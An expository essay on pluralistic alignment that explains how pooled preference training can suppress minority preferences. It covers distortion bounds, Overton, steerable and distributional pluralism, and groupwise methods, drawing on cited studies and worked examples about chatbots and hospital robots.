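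The policy could also ask. Let the cost of giving someone the wrong behaviour be 1, the cost of a question c, the chance that the user wants the alternative p, and the chance that the policy delivers it on request s. If the policy would otherwise use its default, asking is worthwhile when

p × s > c

If 40 in 100 users want B and the policy follows 95% of requests, asking users which behaviour they want is worthwhile when the question is less than 0.38 times as bad as a wrong result. If the policy followed only 0.9% of requests, the limit would be 0.0036, and asking would mostly waste the user's time. A robot that remembers the answer can ask once and use it for hundreds of handovers.

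The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they aren't. A fast handover might injure a frail patient, while a gentle one only delays a healthy patient by a few seconds. The robot should then be gentle until someone tells it otherwise, even if most patients prefer speed.

A robot also needs to know when a choice is coming up. MOSS contains a possible cue, a small network that estimates how far the modes diverge at each moment. Like the network in *MARS Policy*, it learns from what demonstrators did next at similar moments, but its training target also takes account of which mode each of them followed:

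difference between modes / (difference between modes + b × difference within modes + a small constant)

where b is a weight that the developer sets. The value is near 1 at a fork and near 0 where every demonstrator did the same thing. Ma and colleagues use it to decide how far apart to place the noise, but a robot could also use it to time a question. It would still need some other way to judge whether the user cares, because the value is as high for two equivalent routes across a bare table as for a choice that matters to a patient.

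This cue has an advantage over one based on the policy's own samples. If fine-tuning has made a robot always go left, its samples no longer include the other route, so they would never prompt it to ask which way to go. An estimate learned from the original demonstrations would still identify the place where people had gone both ways.

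## Whose preferences survive when people's values differ

One patient can choose the gentle handover and the next can choose the fast one, so a setting can resolve that difference. Other differences are harder to resolve. People who think it wrong to break a promise to a dead parent may object when a chatbot advises anyone to do so, and bystanders in a waiting room can't change the delivery robot's settings. Many users never state a view, so a policy needs a default for them. After preference training, that default depends on how the developer combined many people's judgements.

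### What pooled comparisons hide

A reward model usually learns from many raters. It receives the prompt and the two outputs, but nothing about the person who compared them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but never reaches the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity and, in a dataset that mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, which of the two the rater was asked to judge.

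They imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Low-income students badly need to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme, but 80% of the users have high incomes and would slightly prefer other content. These invented utilities, from 0 to 1, show how useful each group finds each reply:

| Reply | High-income users (80%) | Low-income users (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
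| Mentions the grant | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Leaves it out | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |

If every student picks the reply that is more useful to them, 80% of comparisons favour leaving the grant out. Each comparison counts equally, although a low-income student has 20 times as much at stake as a high-income one. The reply that mentions the grant therefore loses, even though its average utility is 40% higher. A low β then exaggerates the majority's preference, so the trained chatbot would almost never mention the grant.

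With more than two outputs, pooled training can depart from majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare every pair equally often, the reward model ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons an output wins against the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, so it averages 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so it averages 70% and gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A. Without C, which every rater likes less than B, A would have come first. The winner can therefore depend on which losing answers the developer includes.

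A better algorithm can't always fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that it is sometimes impossible to determine from comparisons alone which output has the highest average utility, even with unlimited data. The college chatbot's data would look the same if low-income students barely cared about the grant. This insensitivity to how strongly people care has some merit, because a Borda count usually gives extreme utilities less weight, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

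Their own method has the reward model predict a range of possible rewards for each output, and this range is wide where judgements conflict. They tested it on a dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The text explained 89% and 77% of the variation in rewards when the model learned from each half separately, but only 53% when it learned from both, so the method detected the disagreement even though nobody had labelled it.

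A developer can then train a policy to avoid outputs whose range of possible rewards extends very low. In a test on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply, one version of this method cut the share of prompts for which the reward model gave the harmful reply the higher reward from 32% to 13%. But contested moral answers also have a wide range of rewards, so the same training would probably push a policy away from them and towards answers that nobody much dislikes.

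### Three ways to represent several views

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that people may want when they ask for a model to represent different values. They may want it to present the range of reasonable answers in one response, to adopt a particular perspective on request, or to give each answer as often as a given population would. A policy with one mode can do the first, can do the second only if that mode changes on request, and cannot do the third unless everyone in the population agrees.

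**Overton pluralism** means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers, which a single reply can do by setting out several views. (In politics, the Overton window is the range of ideas the public considers acceptable.) Asked about the promise to the dead parent, a chatbot could explain the case for keeping it and the case for helping the sibling. Both views would survive even if the chatbot gave nearly the same reply every time, so that its outputs had only one mode.

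Preference training may even encourage such replies. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the argument that ordinary alignment is compatible with Overton pluralism, because long replies typically include a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) used RLHF to teach one small model to cover several views, whereas an earlier system needed a set of community-specific models and another model to summarise their outputs. But Sorensen and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer assertive answers, which could train a model to argue for one side. Someone must also decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor choice can give a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one.

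A physical action usually can't combine alternatives in this way, as the averaged route into the obstacle showed. Some compromises are possible, such as a handover at medium speed, but that speed may be too slow for one patient and too rough for another. A robot can list both options first, but it can carry out only one.

**Steerable pluralism** means faithfully reflecting a chosen perspective, such as a philosophical school or a particular culture. The model needs several modes across different instructions, but only one for each. A model with a very narrow default can qualify, but only if its answers change when users ask for another perspective. Dierking and colleagues' model, trained under a strong KL penalty, had such a default but still followed most requests for the opposing view. If a request names a broad group of people, however, the model may produce a stereotype of that group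 instead of the variety of views within it.

**Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of people would keep the promise and 40% would break it, the model should choose to keep it 60% of the time and break it 40% of the time. This is the only one of the three that requires varied responses to an identical prompt. It suits a model that stands in for a population, for example to test a survey or predict what drivers might do. It is a poor fit for giving advice, because the model would repeat harmful opinions in proportion to how many people hold them.

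Sorensen and colleagues compared several models' answers to multiple-choice survey questions with people's answers, before and after alignment. With Americans as the target population, the distance between the model's distribution of answers and people's rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the larger of two Llama 2 models, where 0 would be a perfect match. The distance rose in nearly all of their comparisons. They did not separate preference training from supervised fine-tuning, so preference training may not explain all of the increase. In one line of Olmo 3 models, supervised fine-tuning caused most of the lost variety.

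The three aims can also conflict. A chatbot that sets out every view in each reply does not match the population, because few people answer moral questions that way.

### How far the average user can lose out

Someone who doesn't care about representing every view might still want a policy to be as useful as possible on average. The grant example shows that preference training can fail even at this. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the failure as

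distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy

A distortion of 2 means that users get half of what they could have had. Gölz and colleagues calculate the worst case over all possible populations, so a real population may do much better.

Gölz and colleagues assume that each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model and prefers output x to output y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))). Utilities run from 0 to 1, and k measures how sharply choices follow them. (The paper writes β for k, but this β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) At k = 5, a user chooses an output worth 1 over an output worth 0 about 99% of the time, but chooses an output worth 0.02 over an output worth 0 only 52.5% of the time. How consistently a user chooses one output over another therefore gives some information about how much they care.

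Pooling can destroy that information. Suppose that k is 5 and that 4.8% of users get a utility of 1 from one output and 0 from the others. The remaining users get 0 from that output and 0.02 from each of the others. In pairwise comparisons, the first group nearly always chooses that output, while the second chooses it slightly less than half of the time. The two effects cancel out, so every pair of outputs splits 50/50 in the pooled data. No method can identify the first group's favourite from those data, although its average utility is 2.5 times that of any other output.

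When each user makes one comparison and there are many outputs, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

The limit is 1.08 at k = 1, 2.5 at k = 5 and 5 at k = 10. Nash learning from human feedback reaches it by looking for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in head-to-head comparisons, rather than reducing the comparisons to a single reward. When k is large, the worst case for RLHF and DPO is at least about twice as high. If the policy must also stay close to a reference policy, their distortion can grow exponentially with k.

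The following example, adapted from their proof, shows how this happens. Again k is 5.

| Output | 97% of users | 3% of users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |

C is the best output, but the reference policy almost never produces it, and the limit on how far training can move the policy keeps it rare. The choice is therefore between A and B, and A is more than six times as useful as B on average. But suppose that raters compared A and B with C a thousand times as often as they compared A with B. B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C and A wins only 3.2%, because the 3% who love B nearly always choose it. B therefore gets the higher reward, and training moves the policy towards an output that this 3% love but that is worthless to the other 97% of users.

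In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF against the exponential result. They analyse a version with reward clipping, which limits how extreme a reward can be, and trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the outputs that raters compare and those the reference policy produces. If raters in the example had compared the reference policy's own outputs, C would hardly ever have appeared, and A would have won 71% of its comparisons with B.

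For a representative range of penalty strengths, they show that the worst-case distortion grows roughly in proportion to k times the mismatch, with the mismatch measured on a logarithmic scale. With no mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, and the second narrows the first's conclusion without overturning it. How reassuring the second paper's result is depends on the training data. For example, many of Olmo 3's preference pairs compare other models' replies instead of Olmo's own.

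A policy could score perfectly on this measure with a single mode. The average utility of a random mix of outputs is the weighted average of their separate utilities, so if nothing limits how far the policy can move, no fixed mix beats the best single output. This is why always doing A satisfied more people than copying the 60/40 split when 60 users wanted A and 40 wanted B. The dispute over distortion is about whether training picks the right mode, and resolving it would not settle how many modes a policy should keep.

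### Policies that respond to who is asking

A policy can do better than any fixed mix if it responds to differences between users. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the simplest case. Two equally large groups disagree about which of two outputs is better, and each group gets a utility of 1 from its favourite and 0 from the other. Every fixed mix has an average utility of one half, while a policy that gives each group its favourite has an average of 1.

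Their method learns such a policy from one comparison per user and a list of the groups each user belongs to. The groups can overlap. With enough data, the policy's worst-case distortion matches Gölz and colleagues' limit within every group at once, and approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite that the policy is free to choose.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the new method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in groups defined by age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home. They simulated each person's comparison from their ratings. Average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with the new method, 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 with a coffee chosen at random, which requires no training. The methods that learned one mix for everybody raised average utility but lowered it for several groups. Coffee is a matter of taste, and the researchers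 chose the groups by judgement after seeing some of the data, so the size of the gain may not carry over to moral or political questions.

Demographic groups may also be a poor guide to people's values. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. But people within each group also disagreed a great deal. Their agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A policy that treated all women alike would therefore get many women's preferences wrong.

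*Toward Deployable Pluralistic Alignment in Robotics* instead groups people by the preferences they express. Its method, PREC, learns a few reward models from good-or-bad feedback, and each one serves users with similar preferences. In simulated locomotion tasks, this produced higher overall welfare than one policy for everyone or a separate policy for each person. The individual policies did worse because each person gave little feedback, and some of it was noisy. They are also hard to validate, whereas a developer can reasonably test four or five policies before release.

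### Keeping disagreement in the training data

Ali and colleagues also tested different ways of handling disagreement among raters. They trained seven language models with DPO to be less toxic, using the same ratings each time. The table shows the average change in toxicity compared with no fine-tuning.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
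| The average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

They conclude that disagreement is a useful signal, and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives and weakens alignment. The first conclusion has good support. The training set with every rating was larger, which may explain part of its lead, but averages did nearly as well with only one rating per reply. An average reflects a strong minority opinion that a majority vote discards. If two raters give a reply 2 for toxicity and a third gives it 5, the majority's rating is 2 and the average is 3. Ratings on a five-point scale also reduced toxicity more than yes-or-no ratings did (−0.242 against −0.198), which is further evidence that recording how strongly people feel helps.

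Ali and colleagues found that minority judgements can improve a single shared behaviour, with improvement measured as lower toxicity according to GPT-4o mini. Their results are weaker evidence on whether minority views survived. Averaging reduces a dissenter's view to a small change in a number and leaves no record of the disagreement. The researchers also generated only each trained model's most probable reply to a prompt, so they could not have seen whether it could still give others.

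The choice of raters mattered too, but less. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Training on liberal instead of conservative ratings, or on White instead of Black participants' ratings, raised emotional awareness by about 5 points. The training method made a larger difference. When the researchers trained models for both qualities together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020.

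### Moral reasoning without a method for diversity

In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that training methods that preserve variety did not do as well on moral questions as the researchers had expected. They had expected these methods to do well because moral questions can have several defensible answers. They used MoReBench (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a test with 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria for checking whether a reply identifies the important considerations, weighs the trade-offs and gives usable advice.

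Four of the training methods maximise reward. The fifth, FlowRL, trains towards a distribution in which better answers are more probable but good alternatives keep some probability. The table gives average scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, for everyday dilemmas and for questions that require reasoning within a named ethical theory.

| Method | Qwen, dilemmas | Qwen, theories | Llama, dilemmas | Llama, theories |
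|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

DAPO, PPO and GRPO all maximise reward, but DAPO beat FlowRL every time while PPO and GRPO lost to it every time. The results show that a model can score well here without a method for preserving diversity, but not that maximising reward is generally better. FlowRL is also only one alternative to maximising reward. Its target gives each answer a probability proportional to an exponential of its reward. The usual KL-penalised target does the same, except that it also weights each answer by its probability under the reference policy. Both targets can therefore put most of the probability on a few answers if the exponential is steep.

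The researchers suggest that good moral answers resemble one another more than good mathematical answers do. When they mapped high-scoring replies by meaning in six examples, the moral replies usually clustered more tightly. The scoring probably explains much of this. A reply earns points for covering the considerations on a fixed list, so two thorough replies will discuss the same considerations even if they reach opposite conclusions. The ideal reply is close to Overton-pluralistic, and a policy with one mode can produce it. The scores do not show whether a model that always advised keeping the promise could still make a good case for breaking it.

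A later version of the study, *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, concludes more cautiously that the results do not mean diversity is unimportant, and that developers should check whether their own reward calls for it.

### What uniformity can justify

There are good reasons for a policy to behave in the same way for everyone, but each covers only some differences.

Safety limits apply to behaviour that harms people, no matter how many users prefer it. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may rule out some answers and refuse to steer a model towards some perspectives. But people can disagree about where the limits should be. Men and women in Ali and colleagues' study disagreed about how toxic the same replies were, so any single toxicity threshold will fit one group's judgement better than the other's.

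Equal treatment applies to people with the same needs who make the same request. It is a strong reason not to vary advice at random, because two students with the same income should not depend on luck to hear about a grant. It is also a reason not to guess what people want from their age or gender. But it does not require the same behaviour for people who want different things, since a robot that gives a gentle handover to any patient who asks for one applies the same rule to all of them.

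Predictability matters most for people who have to deal with a policy they don't control, such as a bystander in a corridor or a business that has to answer for its customer-service chatbot. This is a good reason to have a stable default, but a weak reason to refuse an alternative that a user has deliberately requested.

None of these reasons determines which behaviour should be the uniform one. The college chatbot could treat everyone alike by always leaving out the grant or by always mentioning it, and always mentioning it would help low-income students a great deal while barely inconveniencing the rest. A single mode can serve a minority well if the developer knows what they stand to gain or lose.

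Sometimes there has to be a single choice and one group will lose by it. Suppose 90 people in a hospital benefit from fast deliveries and rate the robot's short route at 0.9 and its long route at 0.6. Ten people in the waiting room rate the short route at 0.1 and the long one at 0.8. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas for combining such ratings:

(average of u^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

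Here u is each person's rating, and a larger α gives more weight to the people who are worst off. At α = 0 the formula is an ordinary average, and the short route scores higher, 0.82 to 0.62. At α = 2 the long route scores higher, 0.62 to 0.50. The calculation requires ratings that mean the same thing for everyone. Comparisons do not provide such ratings, and people may exaggerate theirs to get their way. The hospital would also have to choose α, even if the ratings were perfect.
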